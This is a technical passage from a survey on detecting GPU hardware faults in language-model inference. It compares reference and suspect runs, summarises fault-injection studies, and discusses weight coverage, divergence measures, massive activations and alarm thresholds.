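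The rest of the model still used ordinary kernels. On the H100, the attention output in the first block differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the difference spread through the model. Cooper and colleagues compared the gap between the two highest logits at each token. This gap was identical on the A100 and L40S for 98.4% of tokens, but the H100 matched them for only 9.6%.

A test that avoids tensor cores can still reveal a corrupted weight, but it cannot reveal a defect in the tensor cores themselves, which do most of the model's normal work. *Hawkeye* (2026) offers a way to test them by reproducing the tensor-core arithmetic of three GPU generations bit for bit on a CPU. If the order of the sums is also known, an engineer could use it to check a suspect GPU's matrix multiplication without a second GPU of the same type. It is slow, so it is better suited to checking a few matrix multiplications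 than a whole model.

If the two runs can't be made to match bit for bit, higher precision still reduces the noise. LayerCast, a method from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), stores weights in bfloat16 but computes in 32-bit precision. Cooper and colleagues measured how much the gap between the top two logits changed between the A100 and L40S, and found that LayerCast reduced the median change from 0.063 to 0.000018, a factor of about 3,500. Here too, the 32-bit computation may bypass the faulty circuit.

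| Difference between the two runs | How to get identical bits | Reported cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| None: same GPU model, software, batch and arrangement | Fix the random seeds, kernels and communication order | At most 0.01% of step time in training, in measurements by Zheng and colleagues |
| Batch size | Batch-invariant kernels | 34% more time on average in SGLang, according to LMSYS |
| Other requests in the batch | Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency in *BlockLock* |
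| Number of GPUs | Sums in a fixed tree | 22% to 63% more time, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| GPU generation | Fixed-order kernels without tensor cores | Cooper and colleagues matched the matrix multiplications with weights, but not attention on the H100 |
| Number format, such as 8-bit against 16-bit weights | Not possible | The engineer has to measure the noise floor |

### Measuring the noise floor with TTrace

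*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a full method for comparing runs whose bits don't match. It is designed to find software bugs in distributed training, where many GPUs train one model together. The suspect run uses the distributed program, and the reference run trains the same model on a single GPU with simpler code. Both start from the same weights and process the same data for one training step.

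TTrace records the inputs and outputs of each module (a component such as an attention or normalization layer), along with the gradients and updated weights. Before comparing these records, it has to match the values that correspond. Different GPUs may hold different blocks, with the blocks on each GPU numbered from zero, so TTrace converts these numbers back to positions in the whole model. Other GPUs may each hold a slice of the same tensor. The user writes short annotations that specify how the program divides each tensor, and TTrace uses them to put the slices back together.

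This reassembly can reveal an error by itself. TTrace checks that the slices neither overlap nor leave gaps, and that GPUs which should hold identical copies do. If two copies of a gradient differ, for example, the program may have skipped the step that combines them.

TTrace then measures the difference between a reference tensor A and the matching suspect tensor B as a single number:

> relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

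The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A relative error of 0.01 means the difference is 1% as large as the reference tensor. Jiang and colleagues express these errors in multiples of machine epsilon (ε), the relative size of rounding errors in a number format. By a common definition, ε is 1/128 for bfloat16, or about 0.8%.

To find out how much error is normal, TTrace runs the reference twice, adding small random changes to the input the second time, about as large as ε. Every later operation then works with slightly different numbers and rounds them differently, much as it would if the sums had run in another order. The difference between the two runs estimates the noise floor for each recorded tensor, without a second healthy distributed run.

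The estimate has to cover the whole depth of the model because rounding errors build up. Suppose that a layer can enlarge an incoming error by at most a factor C, and that its own arithmetic adds an error of up to aε, where a is a constant. If eₗ is the error after layer l, then

> eₗ ≤ C·eₗ₋₁ + aε

When C is very close to 1, each layer adds about the same amount of error, so the error after L layers is at most about L·aε. This is why Jiang and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to depth. They prove that in a newly initialized transformer with hidden states of length d, C is very likely to be at most 1 plus a term proportional to 1/√d, which shrinks as the hidden states get longer.

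The bound is looser for gradients. Training computes gradients backwards from the last layer, so an error in the gradient for layer l can pass through all the layers after it. The bound is proportional to C^(L+1−l)·ε, which is largest for the first layer. For the first layer of a 128-layer model, the factor multiplying ε is less than 4 if C is 1.01, but about 200,000 if C is 1.1. Jiang and colleagues measured models with up to 128 layers and found that the errors rose gradually and stayed around the size of ε, including in training with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

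A real bug can cause errors in everything computed after it, so large errors may appear in tensors across nearly the whole model. To find the source, TTrace runs both programs again and replaces every module's input with new random values, using the same values in both runs. Errors from bugs and rounding can then no longer pass from one module to the next, so only the modules that compute something wrong still disagree.

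In one example, the distributed program selected the wrong word embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the model. The errors were large in the first few layers, then gradually shrank in the later layers, which were correct. Overwriting the inputs showed that the embedding module was the source.

Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models, and a related library. It detected all 11 known bugs they reproduced and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. For the two bugs they plotted, the errors were around 100ε, while rounding errors in correct runs were around 1ε. TTrace detected the embedding bug in 54 seconds. Detecting it by watching the loss took 6 hours and 40 minutes, because the two loss curves did not differ by 3% until after more than 4,000 training steps.

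### From software bugs to hardware faults

The method should also work for hardware, but the results don't apply directly. A software bug of this kind occurs every time the program reaches the faulty code, whereas a defective GPU may compute correctly for hours. A single training step could therefore easily miss the fault, and the 54 seconds are a poor guide to how long a hardware search would take.

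Overwriting the inputs with random values could also hide a hardware fault that appears only for particular numbers. It would be safer to record each module's inputs in the reference run and feed them to the same module in the suspect run. Each module would still start from correct inputs, and they would be values that occur in real use.

The theorem about C applies to newly initialized transformers, and training changes the weights. An engineer can still run a trained model twice with slightly different inputs and measure the result, but there is no proof that the errors will stay small. Jiang and colleagues also leave inference for future work.

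The reference also has to fit on one device, which rules out the largest models. Jiang and colleagues suggest moving part of the work to a CPU or placing different layers on different GPUs. The second option doesn't split any individual sum, so it shouldn't change the rounding.

The biggest limitation is the size of the errors. An error of 100ε in bfloat16 is almost as large as the correct tensor itself, whereas a single corrupted weight may change very little. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and suppose that a bit flip changes one typical weight by half. With random weights and inputs, the relative error of the whole output is about

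> 0.5 / √(4,096 × 4,096) ≈ 0.00012

This is about 1/64 of ε. Even in the one output number that uses the corrupted weight, the typical error is 0.5/√4,096, or about 0.8%, which is no larger than ε. A perturbation test could therefore miss this fault, but comparing bits would probably reveal it within a few tokens.

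## Choosing where to look and which inputs to run

An engineer can compare the two runs' answers, the hidden states between blocks, or the activations inside each block. Which comparison reveals a fault depends on how far the error travels before later operations mask it. The input matters too, because the comparison can't reveal a corrupted weight if the model doesn't use that weight to process the text.

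### How one error travels

Suppose a block multiplies a matrix X by a weight matrix W, and each row of X holds the numbers for one token. If a compute fault makes one entry of the product wrong, the next matrix multiplication mixes that entry into all of the token's numbers, so its whole row becomes wrong. A corrupted weight affects the same output number for every token, so a whole column of the product becomes wrong, and the next multiplication spreads the error to every entry.

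In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) flipped a high bit in the feed-forward part of one block to trace how weight faults and compute faults spread. The weight fault spread from a column to the whole next matrix. The compute fault spread along one row before the next normalization step masked it.

Normalization can also make things worse. A common version divides each of a token's numbers by their root mean square:

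> output = x / √(mean of x²)

If a token has 4,096 numbers, all equal to 1, and an error turns one of them into 2, the root mean square rises to 1.0004 and the other numbers barely change after normalization. If the error turns it into 10,000, the root mean square rises to about 156. Normalization divides every number by this, so the wrong number shrinks to 64 and the others shrink from 1 to 0.006. This limits the size of the error but corrupts the rest of the token. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) injected errors into two language models and found that a single large error before normalization drastically changed the other numbers after it. This is compatible with the trace by Sun and colleagues, which plots the size of the values, because the huge numbers disappear from such a plot even if the remaining ones are wrong.

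In most current models, normalization works on a copy of the hidden state, while the original carries the error to the next block. Rounding can still remove a small error. Near 10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so an error of 0.01 usually disappears when the model adds it to a hidden-state entry of that size.

Each block computes keys and values from every token's hidden state. Later tokens read these through attention, so an error in one token spreads to the tokens after it, while earlier tokens stay correct. The model computes most of these keys and values during prefill, when it reads the prompt. Xie and colleagues found that errors during prefill did more harm than errors during generation.

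If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, as it should in a comparison, an error changes the choice only when it puts another token's logit above the correct one's. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a mathematical solution, and the final answer was wrong. If the chosen token stays the same, the text may continue unchanged, but wrong keys and values can remain stored and affect a later token.

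### What fault-injection studies have found

Researchers measure masking by flipping bits and counting how often the answer changes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), the broadest study of 2026, tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks. Each trial flipped one random bit in a 16-bit weight or activation, with ten trials per question. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in percent, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming problems).

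| When the fault began | BoolQ, compute fault | BoolQ, weight fault | HumanEval, compute fault | HumanEval, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8 | 82.1 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| At the first answer token | 79.5 | 83.1 | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| At a random later token | 83.7 | 83.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

These are among the largest losses in the study. On BoolQ the first token is the answer, so faults after that token cannot affect the score, although they still corrupt the hidden states. On HumanEval, weight faults did more damage than compute faults because a corrupted weight affects every later token of the program.

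Faults also do more harm at some tokens than at others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token of the solution. Nearly all the answers stayed correct at most positions, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two positions. The researchers suggest that these sensitive tokens are often numbers used in the calculation.

The studies disagree about which blocks are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues report that early and middle blocks correct errors while the last three or four do not, but the difference is small. For their Phi model on ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was 85.2% without faults, 81.3% to 82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with faults in the last three, so most of the loss occurred regardless of which block had the fault. Xie and colleagues found the early blocks more vulnerable. Chai and colleagues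 found that the first block was by far the weakest in Llama 3.2 3B, while in GPT2-large the weak blocks were scattered through the model. An engineer therefore has no good reason to record only the last few blocks or only the first.

Researchers agree more about which parts of a block are most sensitive. Errors do the most damage in the attention output matrix and in the down projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward part. With faults in the down projection of the last block, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to the shape of the matrix, which turns a long vector into a shorter one and concentrates the error. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the normalization that follows both matrices. Their explanation covers more of the evidence, since the attention output matrix usually doesn't shorten its input. Both matrices also write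 directly into the hidden state, so comparing the hidden states between blocks with those of the clean copy is a good way to catch these errors.

Chai and colleagues worked closer to the hardware, flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions read, using six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. With one flip, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced different text, and with eight flips, 85.6% did. These figures overstate silent corruption because they include crashes, which are easy to notice. In 200 cases of silent corruption, they traced 89% to wrong numbers, such as a value of about 0.2 that a flip turned into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from wrong addresses, which made the GPU read or write the wrong place in memory.

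Their most useful result for choosing where to look comes from a separate experiment, with 5,000 runs per model, that compared each part's activations with those of a fault-free run. When the output of an attention or feed-forward part differed, the model's final output was wrong in only about 3% to 6% of cases. This rate was generally below 2% for normalization steps, and it reached 18% in one model for the final matrix, which produces the logits. Checking only the answers would therefore have missed well over 90% of the errors visible inside the blocks.

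In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit, with ten trials per setting, and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming. They sorted the wrong answers into four types: fluent but faulty reasoning, drifting into another language, stopping too early, and meaningless tokens. In mathematics, faulty reasoning was the main type at low rates and meaningless tokens at high ones, with the other two appearing in between. In programming the change was abrupt, and above a rate of 10⁻⁹ all the corrupted answers were meaningless tokens.

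These rates are hard to compare with a single fault. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so a rate of 10⁻⁹ flips about 112 of them at once, while a rate of 10⁻¹² would flip none in most trials. But results at the low end of the range suggest that monitoring only the text may miss damage, because a lightly damaged model can give a fluent answer with a mistake in its reasoning, as healthy models also do.

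Together the studies suggest that a bit flip is most likely to change an answer when it hits the top exponent bit. When Huang and colleagues flipped that bit in 16-bit activations, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.8%, compared with at least 80.5% for every other bit. In the 32-bit registers that Chai and colleagues tested, flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the text in more than 23% of runs for GPT2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Low-order flips, errors at unimportant tokens, and errors that later blocks shrink will usually change some hidden states but not the answer.

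### Outputs, hidden states or internal activations

The places to look also differ in how much data they produce. The sizes below are calculated for Llama 3.1 8B with every number stored in 16 bits. The model has 32 blocks, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

| What to record | Size per token | Where it can place the fault | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | A few bytes | Somewhere in the model | Any error that doesn't change the choice |
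| All logits | 0.26 MB | Somewhere in the model | Errors that disappear before the end |
| Hidden states after every block | 0.26 MB | One block | Errors that disappear inside a block, and faults after the last block |
| Main activations inside every block | 3.9 MB | One matrix or operation | Errors that disappear within a single operation |

Comparing the generated text takes the least work and needs no access to the model's internals, but it is also the least sensitive check. Comparing logits is more sensitive because a fault can change them without changing the chosen token. In a simulated chip running a small image classifier, faults in one group of registers shifted the output numbers in nearly 18% of trials but almost never changed the classification (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*).

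Neither kind of output helps much in finding where the error began. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software bug in vLLM that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 30%. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the mistake in the attention code. The 70 such bugs examined in the paper had causes ranging from the serving program to individual kernels, and their symptoms gave little indication of which part was at fault.

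Hidden states are usually the best place to start. The 32 hidden states for a token take up about as much space as its logits, and they narrow the search to one block. The engineer should also record the vectors that enter the first block, to catch a corrupted embedding, and the logits, to catch a fault after the last block. If the hidden states match for the early tokens and first differ at a later one, a compute fault at that later token is more likely than a corrupted weight, although the early tokens may not have used the weight.

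An engineer cannot tell from hidden states which part of a block is wrong. Nor can they tell whether the block miscalculated or a bit flipped in its stored keys and values after those were computed correctly. In both cases, the hidden state entering the block is correct and the one leaving it is wrong, so the engineer has to compare the stored keys and values themselves.

Comparing activations inside the block can narrow the fault to a single matrix multiplication, and the pattern of wrong entries helps distinguish a corrupted weight from bad arithmetic. These activations take up about 15 times as much space as the hidden states, even without the attention scores. Fast kernels often combine several operations without writing the intermediate results to memory, so recording them may require different kernels, which might not use the faulty circuit. Recording also slows the run and may affect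 whether an intermittent fault appears.

Comparing hidden states is harder if the reference copy runs on different software. For example, vLLM computes queries, keys and values (the three inputs to attention) in one multiplication, while the reference program used by Gu and colleagues computes them in three. Their system uses a language model to match the parts of the two programs and write code that puts the recorded numbers into the same form. The system then looks for the earliest part where the difference stays high. It found the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of their test cases, but these were all software bugs, which are easier to reproduce than hardware faults.

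For a weight fault, the engineer can save most of this effort by working in two passes. The first pass records only hidden states to find the first block that differs, and the second records everything inside that block. The corrupted weight will still be there on the second pass, but a rare compute fault may not recur, so for those it is better to record more the first time. If healthy runs match bit for bit, the engineer can keep a short digest of each activation instead of the full numbers, although a digest shows only that something changed, not by how much.

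Mixture-of-experts models also need a record of which experts process each token. A block in these models has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Sun and colleagues injected faults into the routers of one such model during translation. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of the runs, and at least one word or word piece of the translation changed in 47.4% of those. So in about 41% of all runs, tokens went to the wrong experts but the translation stayed the same. A log of the router's choices takes up very little space and would have made these faults detectable.

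### Inputs that reach every weight

Comparing hidden states can't reveal a corrupted weight if every test input leads to that weight being multiplied by zero. This is common in mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues found that only 20% to 30% of the experts in Phi's mixture-of-experts version were active on ARC and BoolQ. Weight faults introduced during prefill lowered its accuracy on ARC by 0.7 points, half the loss of the ordinary version. The smaller loss is good for users, but a test on the same questions would miss many corrupted weights.

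The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a text uses only the rows of the tokens it contains. A test text with 1,000 different tokens uses less than 1% of the rows in a 128,256-row matrix. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found that embeddings were the part least sensitive to bit flips. Some models also use this matrix to compute the logits. In those models, a corrupted row also changes its token's logit at every position.

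Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, proposed a way to measure coverage. They count a weight as covered if a tiny change to it would change the network's output for at least one test input. In mathematical terms, the gradient of the output with respect to that weight is not zero:

> coverage = covered weights / all weights

One way to build a test set is to repeatedly add the training example that covers the most weights not yet covered. On a small image classifier, 20 examples chosen this way covered 82% of the weights. Increasing the set to 10,000 examples added only 4 percentage points, and the whole training set left about 8% of the weights uncovered. Combining training examples with artificial images generated to target the remaining weights covered 92% with 30 images in total.

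A set of inputs can activate every neuron (one output of a layer) without testing every weight. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input, the weight between them is never tested. With 20 tests on the same classifier, inputs chosen for weight coverage detected 86.2% of random weight changes, compared with 57.6% for inputs chosen for neuron coverage.

This definition needs a threshold for language models. The classifier used an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, but most language models use smooth functions that rarely output zero. Without a threshold, almost any text would count as covering nearly every weight in an ordinary model, including weights whose errors would disappear in rounding. The threshold is easy to apply if the engineer compares activations right after each matrix multiplication, because whether a weight's error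 shows up there depends on the size of the input it multiplies. For each position in the input vector, the engineer can record the largest absolute value across the test set. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these 4,096 maxima describe the coverage of all 16.8 million weights. If only the final output is available, the engineer still needs the gradient, because the error also has to pass through the rest of the model without disappearing.

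For experts, the engineer can count how many tokens each one receives. If a router sends an expert a fraction p of all tokens, and each token is an independent draw, the chance that N tokens all miss it is

> (1 − p)ᴺ

If tokens were independent, an expert that receives one token in a thousand would have a 37% chance of receiving none of 1,000 tokens and about a 0.005% chance of receiving none of 10,000. Real tokens are not independent, because a text about law will keep using similar experts, so the variety of the texts matters as well as their length.

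*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that 600 samples from three subject areas activated about as many neurons as 900 samples from one. The share of experts in use was typically above 90% whatever the data, so a set of inputs can use nearly every expert and still leave many neurons inside them untested. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) ranked the experts in each block by importance. Changing the type of text replaced 22% to 30% of the top eight, while halving or doubling the length of the samples replaced less than 9%. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), most of the neurons selected for a given subject area were in a minority of the experts, and many experts contained few or none.

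A reasonable test set would mix languages, computer code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and the engineer would keep adding texts until the coverage counts stop rising. Rare tokens are easy to add because the text doesn't have to make sense. Running every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 once takes 126 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If an expert still receives no tokens, the engineer can feed it recorded hidden states directly on both machines.

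When only the answers are visible, it also helps to use questions on which the model is nearly undecided, because a small error can change the answer. Short prompts may help too. Huang and colleagues found that adding ten worked examples to a prompt raised Phi's accuracy under faults from 78.5% to 81.8% on ARC, so the examples masked some of the damage. The number of inputs needed also depends on how much of the output is visible. *VerIDeep* used specially constructed images to detect the known attacks on image classifiers, and needed fewer than ten samples when only the top label was visible and fewer than three when the tester could see more of the output.

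A test with high weight coverage can still miss a compute fault. The most promising input for catching one is the workload that was running when the problem appeared.

Deliberate faults are harder to catch because an attacker can choose bit flips that leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged except on particular inputs. Luo and colleagues warn that changes to weights the tests never use can stay hidden and still cause errors on other inputs. If the test set is fixed and public, the attacker can check the flips against it in advance, so a pass provides little assurance. The same is true of LM-Fix's test vector once an attacker knows it. Secret inputs that change regularly make the attack harder, but they could still miss a change triggered only by one rare phrase, which hashing the weights would detect.

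## Choosing a divergence measure and an alarm threshold

Once the two runs are comparable, the engineer must decide whether their hidden states for the same input differ by more than those of healthy runs do. A divergence measure reduces the difference to one number, and the system raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The choice of measure matters because a fault that is obvious with one measure can be undetectable with another.

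A small example shows the differences. Take a hidden state of 4,096 bfloat16 numbers that all equal 1 in the reference run. The suspect run could differ in four ways:

- One entry is 2.
- One entry is a single bfloat16 step too high, at 1.0078.
- 340 entries are one step too high, which stands in for harmless rounding between two healthy runs.
- Every entry is 2.

### Measures of individual entries

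The strictest measure is bitwise equality, which checks whether every bit of the suspect vector b matches the reference vector a. Comparing hashes of the two vectors does the same check with less data. This test catches all four changes, but it doesn't measure their size, and it is useless if rounding differs between healthy runs.

Ma and colleagues used two measures that describe a mismatch in more detail:

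> mismatch frequency = entries that differ / all entries
>
> mismatch severity = average of |bⱼ − aⱼ| / |aⱼ| over the entries that differ

Because severity leaves out the matching entries, thousands of correct numbers don't lower it when one is badly wrong. But dividing by the correct value exaggerates small errors when that value is near zero. If a correct value of 0.000001 becomes 0.001, the severity is 999, even though the change may have no effect on the model. If the correct value is zero, the severity is undefined. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking models that run on other people's hardware, avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

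Mismatch frequency is misleading when healthy runs differ. In the example, rounding changes 8.3% of the entries, while the real error changes only 0.02%.

The largest absolute difference, max |bⱼ − aⱼ|, is good for finding one bad entry in a long vector. It misses small errors spread over many entries, and whether a given difference is large depends on the size of the numbers being compared. A difference of 0.0625 is eight bfloat16 steps for numbers just above 1, but only one step for numbers near 10.

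### Measures of the whole vector

Relative L2 distance, ‖b − a‖ / ‖a‖, is the relative error that TTrace uses. The reference vector in the example has norm √4,096 = 64, so changing one entry from 1 to 2 gives a distance of 1/64, or about 0.0156.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors:

> cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The product a · b is the sum of all aⱼbⱼ. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. Karamat and colleagues use this distance to find corrupted blocks. They show that for a small error it is about half the square of the relative L2 distance, provided the error changes the vector's direction and not just its length. In the example, this gives half of 0.0156², or about 0.00012.

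| Change | Mismatch frequency | Mismatch severity | Largest absolute difference | Relative L2 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry from 1 to 2 | 0.00024 | 1 | 1 | 0.0156 | 0.00012 |
| One entry up one step | 0.00024 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.00012 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Rounding: 340 entries up one step | 0.083 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0023 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Every entry doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

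If rounding makes healthy runs differ by this much, no measure in the table can detect the one-step error. Its relative L2 distance is about 1/18 of the distance caused by rounding, and its cosine distance is about 1/300. Detecting the error requires a bitwise test on deterministic runs.

Rounding in the comparison can also hide small errors. In 32-bit precision, the closest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so a cosine distance of 7 × 10⁻⁹ comes out as zero. The engineer should calculate cosine distances in 64-bit precision.

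For larger errors, the best measure depends on how many entries the fault changes. Suppose the engineer sets each threshold at twice the rounding noise in the table. A single entry would have to change by about 0.25 to exceed the relative L2 threshold of about 0.0045, but only by more than 0.0156 to exceed the threshold for the largest absolute difference. If a fault instead moves all 4,096 entries up by one step, the relative L2 distance rises to 0.0078 and triggers an alarm, while the largest absolute difference is the same as in healthy runs, so it is worth calculating both.

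Cosine distance cannot detect that last fault or the doubling of a vector, because neither changes the vector's direction. The normalization at the start of the next block removes most of the effect of doubling within that block, but the doubled hidden state also bypasses the block and continues through the model, so whatever the later blocks add to it counts for only half as much as it should.

### Comparing output probabilities

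Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the suspect model's next-token probabilities P are from the clean model's probabilities Q:

> KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. If there are only two possible tokens, and a fault changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

> 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

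even though the most probable token is still the same.

Swapping P and Q changes the result, here to 0.037, so the engineer has to use the same order throughout. Putting the suspect model first makes the measure more sensitive to tokens that the fault makes too likely. If a fault raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 0.006 in this order and 0.001 in the other. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) also put the corrupted model first in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, a paper on attacks that flip a single bit. They define a bit's sensitivity as the average KL divergence that flipping it causes over many inputs.

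KL divergence is better for judging how much harm a fault does than for finding it. It misses any error masked by later blocks. It also misses an error that adds the same amount to every logit, because this doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### One bad token among a thousand

All these measures apply to one token at a time, and a text may contain thousands. Averaging the distances over all tokens can hide a compute fault that affects only one. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, each with a normal rounding distance of 0.0023, and a fault changes one entry of one token from 1 to 2. That token's relative L2 distance rises to about 0.016, seven times the normal level, but the average over the text rises by only 0.6%.

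Treating the whole text as one long vector also dilutes the error. The fault on its own then gives a relative L2 distance of

> 1 / (64 × √1,000) ≈ 0.0005

which is well below the rounding noise. It is better to calculate the distance for each token and keep the largest.

In *DiFR*, a method for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that an average score can miss a rare fault in token generation. They simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and chose at random between the two highest-ranked options. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their average score could not separate the bug from normal variation, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations could.

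Averages work better for small differences that affect every token, such as those from the wrong quantization. To detect these, Karvonen and colleagues also compared hidden states. They used random projections to compress each one to a few numbers, then measured the L2 distance between the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The same compression could save space in a search for hardware faults, but the compressed numbers don't show which entry of the hidden state is wrong.

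### When a few entries outweigh the rest

In many language models, a few entries of the hidden state are thousands of times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, recorded entries with magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 in Llama 2 7B, where the median was 0.2. They loosely define a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. These entries occupy a few fixed positions in the vector and appear only at certain tokens, mainly the first token and punctuation marks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that a hidden representation typically contains fewer than ten of them.

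They can make L2 and cosine distance almost blind to the rest of the vector. Suppose a vector contains both of those large entries, and the other 4,094 all have the median size of 0.2. The two large entries give the vector a length of about 3,044. If a fault reversed the sign of every other entry, the distances would be

> relative L2 = (2 × 0.2 × √4,094) / 3,044 ≈ 0.0084
>
> cosine distance ≈ 0.000035

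Almost every number in the vector is wrong, yet the relative L2 distance is about the size of one bfloat16 rounding step. Rounding also does more harm in such a vector. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 2,622 are 16 apart, so one rounding step in the largest entry can exceed the L2 norm of all the ordinary entries together, which is 12.8.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations develop in seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the hidden state, the middle blocks carry them, and one or a few late blocks cancel them. In every model, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. In Llama 2 7B, once these activations appeared, the vectors of different affected tokens had cosine similarities close to 1. Cosine distance at the first position might therefore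 barely rise even if the suspect run had read the wrong first token.

This life cycle can also make an error seem to disappear and return. Suppose an early fault changes one ordinary entry from 1 to 2 in the original example, giving a relative L2 distance of 0.0156. The distance drops to 0.0003 when two massive activations of the sizes above appear, although the error is still there, and returns to 0.0156 when a late block cancels them. An engineer could mistake the drop for masking and the rise for a second fault.

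The comparison should still include the massive entries, because some models depend on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these entries to zero in Llama 2 7B, perplexity became infinite on all three of their test texts. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.3 to more than 18,000 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4.

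Small faults can also create or remove massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single number in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. An error in that number could change the whole vector, and L2 distance would show the change clearly.

The engineer can therefore test the massive entries and the ordinary ones separately. A more general solution is to divide each difference by the usual difference sⱼ between healthy runs for that entry:

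> zⱼ = |bⱼ − aⱼ| / sⱼ

The largest zⱼ then reveals an unusual change in any entry, whether its values are large or small. If some entries never differ between healthy runs, sⱼ needs a small minimum value to avoid division by zero.

Another option is to compare what each block adds to the hidden state instead of the hidden state itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in the middle blocks, the additions to the affected positions were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there.

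Some models don't need these precautions. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. In models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, an extra normalization step after each part of a block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without making the model worse. Checking the largest entries on a clean run shows whether a model has massive activations.

### Setting the threshold from clean runs

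To set a threshold, the engineer runs many inputs through two healthy copies and calculates the same distance used in the real test. The two copies should differ in the same ways as the suspect and the reference will, for example in batch size or GPU type. The threshold can be the 99.9th percentile of these distances, as in Karamat and colleagues' method, so about one healthy comparison in 1,000 exceeds it.

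A threshold has to be calculated from the same quantity it is applied to. Karamat and colleagues apply their threshold to the cosine distance at each block, but in their appendix they calculate it from the change in distance between neighbouring blocks. Since rounding errors can build up with depth, the distance at a late block may be larger than any single change, even in a healthy model. A threshold based on the changes could then cause false alarms.

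Each block should also have its own threshold, because one limit for the whole model would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Jiang and colleagues reject a single limit based on machine epsilon because errors accumulate and different parts of a model use different number formats. Yao and colleagues compared 32-bit results across GPU types and found that the differences did not grow steadily with depth but peaked sharply at particular operations.

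Estimating a 99.9th percentile takes several thousand clean inputs. With only 1,000 independent inputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them exceeds the true percentile, which would make the estimated threshold too low. With 3,000 inputs the chance is 5%. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so 1,000 tokens from one document can't replace 1,000 documents.

Yao and colleagues needed fewer inputs because they added a safety margin. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and recorded the absolute and relative differences for each operation at a range of percentiles from the 1st to the 100th. For each percentile, they took the largest value across all inputs and pairs of GPUs and multiplied it by three to provide the margin. The high percentiles can reveal a few large errors, while the middle ones can reveal a small shift in many entries. The system raised no false alarms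 on 1,000 honest runs, which is good evidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%.

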